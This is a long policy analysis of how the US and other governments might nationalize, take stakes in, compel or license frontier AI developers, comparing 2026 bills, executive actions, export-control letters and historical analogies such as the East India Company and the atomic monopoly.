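The president would appoint a seven-person commission from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the commission would vote the public's shares and choose directors. It would hold half of the votes, so the other shareholders could force a tie if they all voted against it. But many small shareholders never vote, so the commission would usually have a majority of the votes cast. Its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even against the other owners' financial interests, and the bill would protect them from lawsuits for doing so. This degree of control makes the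 plan closer to absorption than to an ordinary investment.

The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competing companies. American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, doubts that anyone could enforce this, because the federal directors on every board would share the same goals. For a similar reason, American antitrust law bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors.

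The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (BillTrack50, 2026) would require companies with other lines of business to split off their AI work within 90 days. This resembles the separation of the Hudson's Bay Company's fur trade from its role governing territory, but the split would be less clean for Google, which uses its AI models in its search engine.

The promised payments look optimistic. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 percent of the fund a year would give everyone in the country more than $1,000. That comes to $350 billion a year. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Since the fund would receive only half of any dividend, the companies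 would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Nvidia and a few others make large profits, but Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make none.

The fund could also work against the ban on superintelligence. Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments, but people whose checks grow with the companies' value would have a financial reason to allow such developments. The British Treasury had a similar incentive once it took a share of the East India Company's revenue in 1767.

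The bill, S. 4825, has one sponsor. The last action listed on BillTrack50 is its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June. Like the ban, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

### What half of Anthropic would cost

Sanders would pay the shareholders nothing. If the government instead bought half of Anthropic at its market price on 4 December, it would pay about $1.08 trillion, or more than $3,000 for every American. Anthropic went public on 19 November at $83 a share. The Associated Press reported that the shares closed that day 17 percent above the offer price, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. By 4 December, according to Fortune, they stood about 45 percent above the offer price, which put the company's value at about $2.17 trillion (1.75 × 1.45 ÷ 1.17).

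Buying newly issued shares, the kind Sanders's bill would create, would cost twice as much. The money would go to the company instead of its shareholders, so the government would have to put in as much as the company was already worth, $2.17 trillion, to own half of it.

If investors expect a friendly purchase, these are minimum prices, because investors would hold out for a premium. If they expected a seizure instead, the price would fall before the government bought anything.

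### Smaller stakes

President Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in AI companies and make the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025 (Ma, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, 2026). The talks were about shares that companies would give voluntarily. In July, Altman suggested that each leading company give the government a 5 percent stake (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, 2026). Such a stake in Anthropic would now be worth about $108 billion.

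A company may offer the government an ownership stake to gain protection. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A government that owns part of a company has some reason to keep it in business.

Five percent of the votes would not give the state control unless the stake came with a veto. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration already holds stakes in about 20 companies, some of them through "golden" shares, which carry vetoes. The golden share the government took in U.S. Steel in 2025 lets the president stop the company from closing certain plants or moving its headquarters. A similar share in an AI developer, with a veto over releasing new models, would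 give the state more control over the dangerous decisions than half of the ordinary shares would.

None of these plans had produced a public stake when Anthropic was preparing to go public. In *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, Hornstein expected public pension plans to profit from AI long before the proposals were carried out.

### Compulsion and gradual control

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government exert some control over companies without owning them. The government can make a company fill defense orders before those of other customers, direct the allocation of scarce materials and facilities, and demand information. President Joe Biden used the act in 2023 to require developers to report safety tests and large computing clusters.

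The Pentagon's threat to use the Act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions remains legally untested. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former engineer at a leading developer who writes as jhallard explains that if the company already sells a model, the government can at least name what it wants. But if the model itself refuses certain requests, the government would have to order a retrained version, which doesn't exist and which it could not specify precisely.

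The Act is also a poor tool for a permanent takeover. Its original powers to requisition property lapsed in 1953, and most of its remaining powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

The Cairo Review expects the United States to gain control in stages. The government first learns what developers are doing, through reports and tests such as the early access it arranged in June. It then attaches conditions to training and release. Later it brings companies into classified projects, relies on them for defense and directs some of their computing capacity. Seizure would become a serious option only if these steps failed or a crisis intervened. The crisis might be a model that crosses a dangerous threshold, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on a model, or a Chinese breakthrough.

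This is what The Cairo Review means by "soft nationalization", and it considers the process well under way. Other writers use the phrase for shareholdings, so it is nearly useless for classification. The process starts with disclosure and licensing and becomes absorption when the company can no longer refuse. An arms manufacturer that depends on the Pentagon can still decline a contract, though not without consequences. After 1784, the East India Company still owned its army but had to follow ministers' orders about it.

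### Steering in China

China has gone further than the United States toward controlling AI developers, also without taking ownership of them. Officials can influence private developers through model registration, security reviews, data rules, public contracts, the allocation of computing power and Communist Party channels. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to seize companies because it has so many other ways to direct them.

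Shareholding can be one of these ways. In 2021 a state-backed fund took a 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with one of its three board seats.

Seizing an AI company could also weaken it. The best Chinese models come from companies that compete for young engineers, pay them well and let them experiment. If the state took over one of these companies and its researchers left, the company could fall behind even with better access to chips. Chinese planning documents stress recruitment, pay reform and support for private firms, which suggests officials are aware of the problem.

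According to The Cairo Review, Beijing might act more forcefully if a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious incident, or if a conflict over Taiwan threatened its supply of computing power. Even then, it would probably begin with tighter licenses and direct instructions. The Chinese government may have less access to domestic models than the American government does. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese developers are deeply involved in military work, whereas American agencies already use American models for cyber operations. This is weak evidence because the Chinese government is secretive, but it is a reason not to assume that a state with more control over developers also has more access to their models.

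### The case for a takeover

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, regards public control of AI as a question of sovereignty. His *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) starts from the industry's own warnings, such as a senior Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Outsiders can't tell whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to impress investors, and Ackerman thinks people who would make them for either reason should not control the technology. He wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without compensation.

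Ackerman also objects that the companies are embedding themselves in the "Security State". A takeover would not solve that by itself, because it would give the models to the government that runs the security agencies. Unless Congress kept those agencies away from the models, the company could no longer refuse them access.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make a narrower case for nationalization in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that developing frontier models may never be profitable because each model is expensive to train and loses its lead within months, and competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. They propose that the public rescue the useful part of the business if investors abandon the companies. Government laboratories overseen by Congress would develop the models,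 and local or regional utilities would run the data centers for a regulated fee.

Waiting for a collapse would make the takeover easier. Shares would be cheap, and fewer private employers could outbid the government for researchers, even though the plan would cut researchers' pay to civil service levels. But the Dutch state waited for its East India Company to fail and had to take on the company's debts. Schneier and Sanders oppose a generous payout to investors, but somebody would still have to honor or cancel enormous contracts for computing power.

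Their condition has not been met. They wrote in August, when technology shares were falling, but three months later investors paid about $81 billion for new Anthropic shares.

### The case against

*Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, Cato, 2026) objects that the government would be regulating and competing in the same market. A regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that lowered the value of the public's shares, and a purchasing office might favor the company that the government partly owned. The paper adds that officials with a say over a model's design could restrict what it tells people about the government.

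David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, fears the same thing on a larger scale. Ma quotes him warning that a government AI could "rewrite history" and make public benefits depend on approved behavior.

Huddleston and DeHaven also doubt that officials can predict which companies will succeed, noting that MySpace and Yahoo once looked secure. Adam Thierer argues similarly in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that markets reveal which ideas work by letting many companies try, and that public ownership would replace this process with political choices. This is a strong argument against buying into one favored company, but a weaker one against Sanders's plan, which would take half of every company above the threshold and so would not initially choose among them.

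*America Doesn’t Need a New East India Company* (2026), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, recounts what followed the British government's loan to the East India Company in 1773. To help the Company repay it, Parliament let it sell its surplus tea in the American colonies on terms local merchants couldn't match, which helped provoke the Boston Tea Party. On this view, a state with money in a company will bend the rules in the company's favor, even if the state's stake is formally passive, because managers want to please an owner who also regulates them.

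The tea episode is good evidence against half measures, and especially bailouts, but weaker evidence against a complete takeover, which is how Britain eventually stopped one company from being both merchant and ruler.

As an alternative to nationalization, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that one or more ordinary corporations develop artificial general intelligence, with people and governments all over the world free to buy shares. The host government would regulate safety but promise not to expropriate the company. Rival powers such as China could each own perhaps up to a fifth of it, which would give them less reason to race against or sabotage it.

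Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans make up 4.2 percent of humanity, so if they shared a project equally and everybody else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92.

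Both numbers are close to the maximum, so the difference isn't large. The comparison also combines profits with influence. An American without savings would have a vote over a public project but none over Bostrom's corporation, unless a government or charity bought shares for them. Bostrom accepts that this is unequal but argues that people in poor countries would have even less say under the realistic alternatives.

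The promise not to expropriate is a bigger problem, because a government would be most tempted to break it just as the company was about to become more powerful than the government. Bostrom would make breaking the promise harder by placing data centers in several countries, whose governments could seize them if the US government expropriated the company. That would protect the investors, but it would also give more governments a chance to steal the model weights.

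### Law and staff

Congress could nationalize a developer if it paid the owners. The Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property without just compensation, so Ackerman's version would almost certainly fail in court. Huddleston and DeHaven cite the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who thinks Sanders's version would fail too, because it would be a confiscation even if it were called a tax. Sanders's defenders could answer that courts have rarely struck down a tax as a taking, although few taxes have demanded half of a company. A president acting without Congress would be less likely to succeed. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

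Keeping the staff may be harder for a government than winning in court. When Britain took over the East India Company's army, thousands of its European soldiers went home. In a fictional scenario by Jhallard, the government forces Anthropic, step by step, to retrain a model. Three or four senior researchers leave in the first month. Other teams have to reorganize, customers notice that the models have stopped improving, and the government ends up controlling a company no longer at the frontier. Some of the scenario's premises are real. California law lets researchers move to a competitor at will, and many of the most important researchers are already rich.

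Sanders's tax would add to this problem by halving the value of the shares employees already hold. They could join a company too small to be taxed, but that company would owe half its shares too once it grew large enough. Losing employees may also matter less as AI takes over more of the research.

### Joint projects

A government can also start or direct its own program, with companies taking part. The most important questions in classifying such a project are who owns the models and whether private rivals may continue their work.

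In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to develop artificial general intelligence. The commission proposed a very large subsidy, with long-term government contracts and money for leading AI and data center companies. The Pentagon would also give their supplies its highest priority rating. The recommendation did not call for transferring models to the state or restricting private competitors. In the original Manhattan Project, by contrast, the army owned the plants and companies such as DuPont ran them.

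The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order a year later, is a public research program. The Department of Energy is to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI to speed up research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to work with it. The companies keep their own models and still compete, while the government owns the laboratories and data. The order left the ownership of jointly developed inventions to later rules. The program does not prohibit, absorb or license any developer, but it could grow into the state substitute for them that the government now lacks.

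The journalist Ezra Klein has suggested a "public option", a government language model. A public model that competes with private ones takes nothing from their owners, though CEI counts the proposal as outright nationalization.

Proposals for an international laboratory vary more. Many refer to CERN, the physics center near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 and own together. European supporters of a "CERN for AI" mostly want a public laboratory that would work alongside companies. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would own the models jointly and forbid anyone else to develop them, including companies and the members' own governments.

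Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined in 2024 whether Western governments should merge their countries' developers into a single project. A single project would have no Western competitors, so it could more easily slow down for safety. But it might also alarm China into moving faster. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already treat the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a company's values limit its use of AI.

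A single project could also make security better or worse. It would have fewer sites to guard and more help from the state, but it would be a bigger target for foreign spies. The army guarded the Manhattan Project, yet several people who worked on it passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Forethought leaned against a merger, mainly because the people in charge of the only project would have so much power and no rival to check them. This is a judgment about risks that nobody can measure, but the analysis does show that a single project might not help in the race with China, which is the usual argument for having one.

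A project that absorbs existing developers is a form of absorption, whatever it is called. Forethought's merged project would do this. Keeping it the only Western project would also require a ban that applies only to private developers, since otherwise new companies could hire the people who left. The commission's program would neither absorb existing developers nor ban private ones.

In one version of Bostrom's plan, governments would give special privileges to a single "AGI Corp". They could subsidize it, let it buy up its competitors and obstruct their access to chips, while private investors kept the profits. This is close to how England founded the East India Company, with a monopoly from the state, capital from shareholders and a hope that both would benefit. In 1962, the US Congress similarly created Comsat, a private corporation with a privileged role in international satellite communication.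 Comsat then represented the country in Intelsat, the multinational satellite consortium that some writers now suggest as a model for AI. Unlike the East India Company, Comsat never raised an army, and regulators supervised it closely. But Bostrom's company might become stronger than its regulators, a risk that satellites did not pose. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several, and the version with several is close to the present arrangement.

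### The atomic monopoly and its licensees

Unlike the power of the chartered companies, which the state took from private holders, American nuclear production began under government control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Manhattan Project's plants from the army to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. It made the government the owner of all fissionable material in the country, with compensation for anyone who had to give some up, and the only lawful owner of the plants that produced it in quantity. Contractors such as General Electric still ran these plants, but they could not own them or sell what they made. This private-only ban was easy to impose because the state had built almost everything itself.

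The monopoly lasted eight years. It did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949 or Britain from testing one in 1952. By 1954 both countries were also working on nuclear power, and American companies wanted to build reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under license. The government kept its monopoly on weapons. It also owned the reactor fuel and leased it to the companies until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

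Congress could open nuclear power to private companies and keep the government's monopoly on weapons because reactor fuel and bomb material are physically different. Ordinary reactor fuel is only a few percent uranium-235 and can't explode like a bomb, which needs a far higher concentration, and inspectors can measure the difference. With AI, the same model may both help programmers and break into networks, so a government monopoly would be harder to open only in part.

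Licensing also needed government support at first. Companies hesitated to build reactors until 1957, when Congress limited their liability for accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, the same conflict that Huddleston and DeHaven expect if the government owns shares in AI companies. After years of complaints that the commission was too lenient, Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave licensing to a separate agency.

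## Licensing regimes for frontier AI

Since 1954, American companies have needed a federal license to own a nuclear reactor. No American statute requires a license to train or release an AI model, but in June 2026 the government kept the newest models of two leading developers off the open market. Several proposals would give such decisions a clearer legal basis, though most would not license developers in the strict sense.

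### Four designs

People who call for "licensing" AI may mean any of four designs. A developer license approves the company, which may then build and sell models on the license's terms. Model approval applies to each model before its release. Under accreditation, the state decides which outside evaluators may inspect a developer, but the developer itself needs no permission. A stop power lets the state halt a model after finding it dangerous. American aviation regulators use all four. They certify manufacturers, approve each aircraft design, appoint outside inspectors and can ground a plane.

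Only developer licenses and model approval require permission in advance. This matters most when officials are slow or unsure, because a model that needs approval stays off the market until they decide, while one they only have the power to stop goes on sale in the meantime. Accreditation alone doesn't change this, though it may give officials better evidence.

### From a voluntary order to an export license

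On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed the director of the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with officials. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order also said that it should not be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

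Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export license before the company gave any foreign person, even one of its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter did not restrict American customers, but Anthropic could not reliably tell them apart from foreign ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways of getting around the models' safeguards, and that these weaknesses were minor and also found in other companies' models.

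In late June the department relaxed the controls to let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which the department noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". A few days later the department withdrew the controls entirely. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

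On 26 June, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that, at the government's request, it would first release its new model only to a small group of partners, and that it had told the government who they were. It called this a short-term step and objected to making it the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

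### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. It says the president now controls which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it.

The government says the scheme is voluntary and the letter to Anthropic was an ordinary use of export powers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export controls bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and did not need review by other departments. A congressman then asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal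 to limit the dissemination of the models".

Kessler had just described what could happen to a company that declined. In June and July, the system worked much like model approval for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the letter did most likely rely on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a license for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had used such letters fairly often, mainly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but never to cut off every foreigner in the world. Congress did not write the act to govern the release of AI models. It contains no test for when a model is too dangerous and no deadline for clearing one. Congress also exempted most decisions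 under it from the usual rules on judicial review.

The secrecy makes political abuse easier. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" shortly before an election, but not its Democratic counterpart. It has no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the government reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it, so outsiders can't check how officials choose partners or whether later releases have also needed their consent.

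The White House added another voluntary scheme, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*) On 3 December, it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so the companies have to choose auditors a month before that deadline. Because the commitments are voluntary, a bad audit would not by itself stop a release.

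### Four proposals for a statute

The table compares two bills in Congress with proposals from the two developers whose models the government held back.

| | FRONTIER Act | Risk Evaluation Act | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Evaluators inspect the largest developers; emergency orders can reach anyone who trains a model with over 10^26 operations | Developers of systems trained with over 10^26 operations | Developers of "the most capable" models, with no figure given | Frontier developers |
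| What triggers review? | A regular assessment, at least every six months, or new evidence of danger | A planned release | A planned public release | An outside evaluation, then a government petition |
| Who decides? | The secretary of commerce | The Energy Department runs the tests, but nobody rules on the release | The developer | A federal judge |
| On what standard? | Imminent catastrophic risk | Cooperation with the tests | The developer's own judgment | Imminent catastrophic risk |
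| What appeal? | A hearing in the department, then the courts once an order is final | No special procedure | None needed, since officials can't block a release | The ordinary appeal courts |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking ability led her to support the bill. The bill has been before House committees since 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

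The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to file an annual disclosure statement before building or running a frontier model. The bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a complete statement, so this requirement is a form of registration rather than a license. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

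Evaluators would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might help someone build a weapon, or might itself carry out a cyberattack unsupervised. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. An evaluator would thus have to weigh the value of future medical discoveries against the chance of an attack that has never happened. The standard also lets a very useful model be more dangerous than a less useful one, even though the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

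Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such orders would be the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on that ground. The clause might not prevent another letter like the one Anthropic received. In his letters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "diversion risks", the danger that a product will reach the wrong people, and a later administration could likewise say it was acting on grounds other than catastrophic risk.

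The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would create a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, which could include the model's code and weights. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A developer could release a model that had not passed the tests, as long as it had cooperated with them. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

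OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed the June order. The law would eventually require the most capable models to undergo tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Democratic governments would set the rules, as OpenAI writes they ultimately must, but each developer would still decide whether its own model was safe enough to release.

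Anthropic has asked for a stronger government power, at least in principle. On the day of the June letter, it wrote that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a fair and transparent statutory process. The draft bill that Politico published on 16 October would make such blocking difficult. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

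Under the draft, a judge would decide instead of a cabinet secretary, and evaluators could certify themselves instead of needing a license. These differences from the FRONTIER Act matter more than the damage threshold, which drew some of the criticism. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) put the threshold in its headline, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says they come from California law.

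Cimino defends the court's role because a power to halt models "should be guarded against abuse", but concedes that the bar can't be so high that nobody uses it. His full reply appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws. Even Hashim, a severe critic, thinks the draft handles company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

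None of the four proposals would require advance permission. The Risk Evaluation Act and OpenAI's blueprint call for a government test before release but give the testers no veto. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft include ways to block a model but don't require a government test before release. The American arrangement that most resembled a license in 2026 came after an order that disclaimed licensing.

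### Europe and China

The European Union's *AI Act* (2024) also lets developers release models without prior approval. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. From August 2026 the Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

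China comes closer to requiring approval for models. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Provincial internet regulators test the service's answers. But the tests focus on political and other forbidden content, and the rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

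### One dangerous model, several timetables

Suppose Calder, the imaginary developer, has grown large enough to meet every threshold. Two weeks before Calder plans to release a new model, its outside evaluator finds that the model would let an amateur break into the network of a hospital or power company.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator that thought the danger imminent would have until Thursday to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could issue a provisional order the same day, without first hearing from Calder if there was no time, and it would take effect as soon as Calder received it. Calder would have ten days to request a hearing, and the department would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order could last up to 45 days. After that, the secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it on fresh findings. Calder could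 not go to court until the order was final, except on constitutional grounds, so a mistaken provisional order could bind it for more than six weeks. The secretary would not have to act on the referral, so a real danger could also go unaddressed.

The evaluator might instead find the danger serious but not imminent, since the model would still be confined to Calder's data centers. If this finding overturned an earlier favorable report, the department would hear of it within a week. But Calder's formal response would not be due for another three weeks, by which time the model would be on sale.

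Under Anthropic's draft, officials could ask a judge for a temporary restraining order without notifying Calder, and judges can grant these within hours. Such orders normally last up to 14 days, with one extension. The department would then have to prove that the model was dangerous. This could be about as fast as the FRONTIER Act's procedure if the evidence was clear. But if the evidence was doubtful, a judge might let the release go ahead, whereas a FRONTIER Act order would stay in force while the two sides argued.

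Calder could release its model on schedule under the other two American proposals. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would test the model and recommend safeguards, and Calder would publish the findings and its response. Bad publicity or the fear of lawsuits might persuade Calder to wait. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department could repeat the evaluator's test, but once Calder had handed over everything required, the department would need some other law to stop the release. An auditor hired under the White House Accord could warn Calder but could not stop the release.

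The practice of June 2026 would be the quickest, though Calder might not tell the government about the finding. If officials learned of it, the Commerce Department could forbid foreign access by letter that afternoon, and Calder would probably have to hold the model back from everyone. OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance and Anthropic about two and a half weeks, but neither had any guarantee of how long it would take.

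In Europe, the Commission could require Calder to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, but it would first have to gather information and perhaps run its own tests. That would probably take longer than two weeks, and the order would not affect a release in the United States. Chinese officials could refuse to register the service if tests designed to find forbidden content revealed its hacking ability.

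Calder would still have the weights in every case. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes dangers from storing a model, but its emergency orders cover only development, release and internal use. A thief could therefore still steal the suspended model. If Calder had planned to publish the weights, an order issued a day too late would be nearly useless.

### Mass markets and missing expertise

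The American government controls military contractors largely by being their main customer. AI developers sell to mass markets, so a government that wants to restrain a developer needs power over its products.

Using that power affects many more people. The embassy in Baghdad still had guards after the State Department replaced Blackwater, but customers all over the world lost Anthropic's models at once when the company switched them off. Mowshowitz believes this permanently damaged relations with American allies and trust in American technology. It is too early to call the damage permanent, but a regulator will hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals and banks use every day. This is a strong argument for reviewing models before release, when few people depend on them.

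Review before release, however, requires officials who understand the models. A retired officer can judge whether a guard should have fired, but a developer usually knows more about its model than anyone in government. Kessler told the House committee that the government makes its own assessments, pointing to CAISI. Yet OpenAI wants mandatory testing to wait until CAISI has secure funding, better hiring powers and access to classified computers. OpenAI has an interest in delay, but a weak testing center would have to either take the company's word or hold up models it could not assess.

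The FRONTIER Act would bring in outside expertise by giving licensed evaluators access to a developer's records, staff and systems. But the developer would choose its own evaluator, which would make it easier for the industry to capture evaluators.

### Capture, political abuse and incumbents

Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators who certify themselves, as in Anthropic's draft, to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act addresses this by revoking an evaluator's license if a model it verified turns out not to be safe enough, unless the evaluator had warned about the problem. But the bill also shields evaluators from almost all lawsuits, so losing the license would be their main risk. If only two or three firms could do the work, the department might be as reluctant to revoke a license as the State Department was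 to stop using Blackwater.

Aviation shows the risk of letting companies inspect their own products. American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Flying remains very safe, as defenders of delegated inspection can point out, but aviation regulators learned from decades of smaller accidents, and AI regulators may not have as many chances to learn.

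Companies can also influence the rules before anyone enforces them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding American state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Industry influence could explain this, but so could legislators' caution about imposing untested rules.

Any stop power could be abused for political ends. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary of commerce to explain what would end an order, notify Congress within three days and publish every final order, with redactions. In June, by contrast, the government published neither its letter to Anthropic nor its reasons. The act would still leave an order without ordinary court review for 45 days, which is a long time during an election campaign or just before a product launch. A company the president disliked might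 win its case too late. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a court examine a provisional order within days while the order stayed in force.

Hashim sees Anthropic's draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. Its caution is understandable after the Pentagon's designation and the export controls. Mowshowitz also takes the danger of abuse seriously but thinks the government must be able to take a model down first and argue later, because some AI accidents might be irreversible. The government has already shown it can do this by letter, so a formal procedure with a quick appeal would protect companies better than the present practice. Anthropic's draft would not fully protect them either, because it leaves export controls in place, according to Cimino.

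A common objection to licensing is that it entrenches incumbents, who can afford lawyers and auditors that newcomers can't. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this by reserving its heaviest duties for the richest developers, but the exemption is too wide. An independent developer that had raised $20 billion from investors but had no revenue would need neither an evaluator nor a disclosure statement. Officials could still issue it an emergency order, but they would have no inspector inside the company to tell them that one was needed. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and the bill would also bar states from requiring their own audits.
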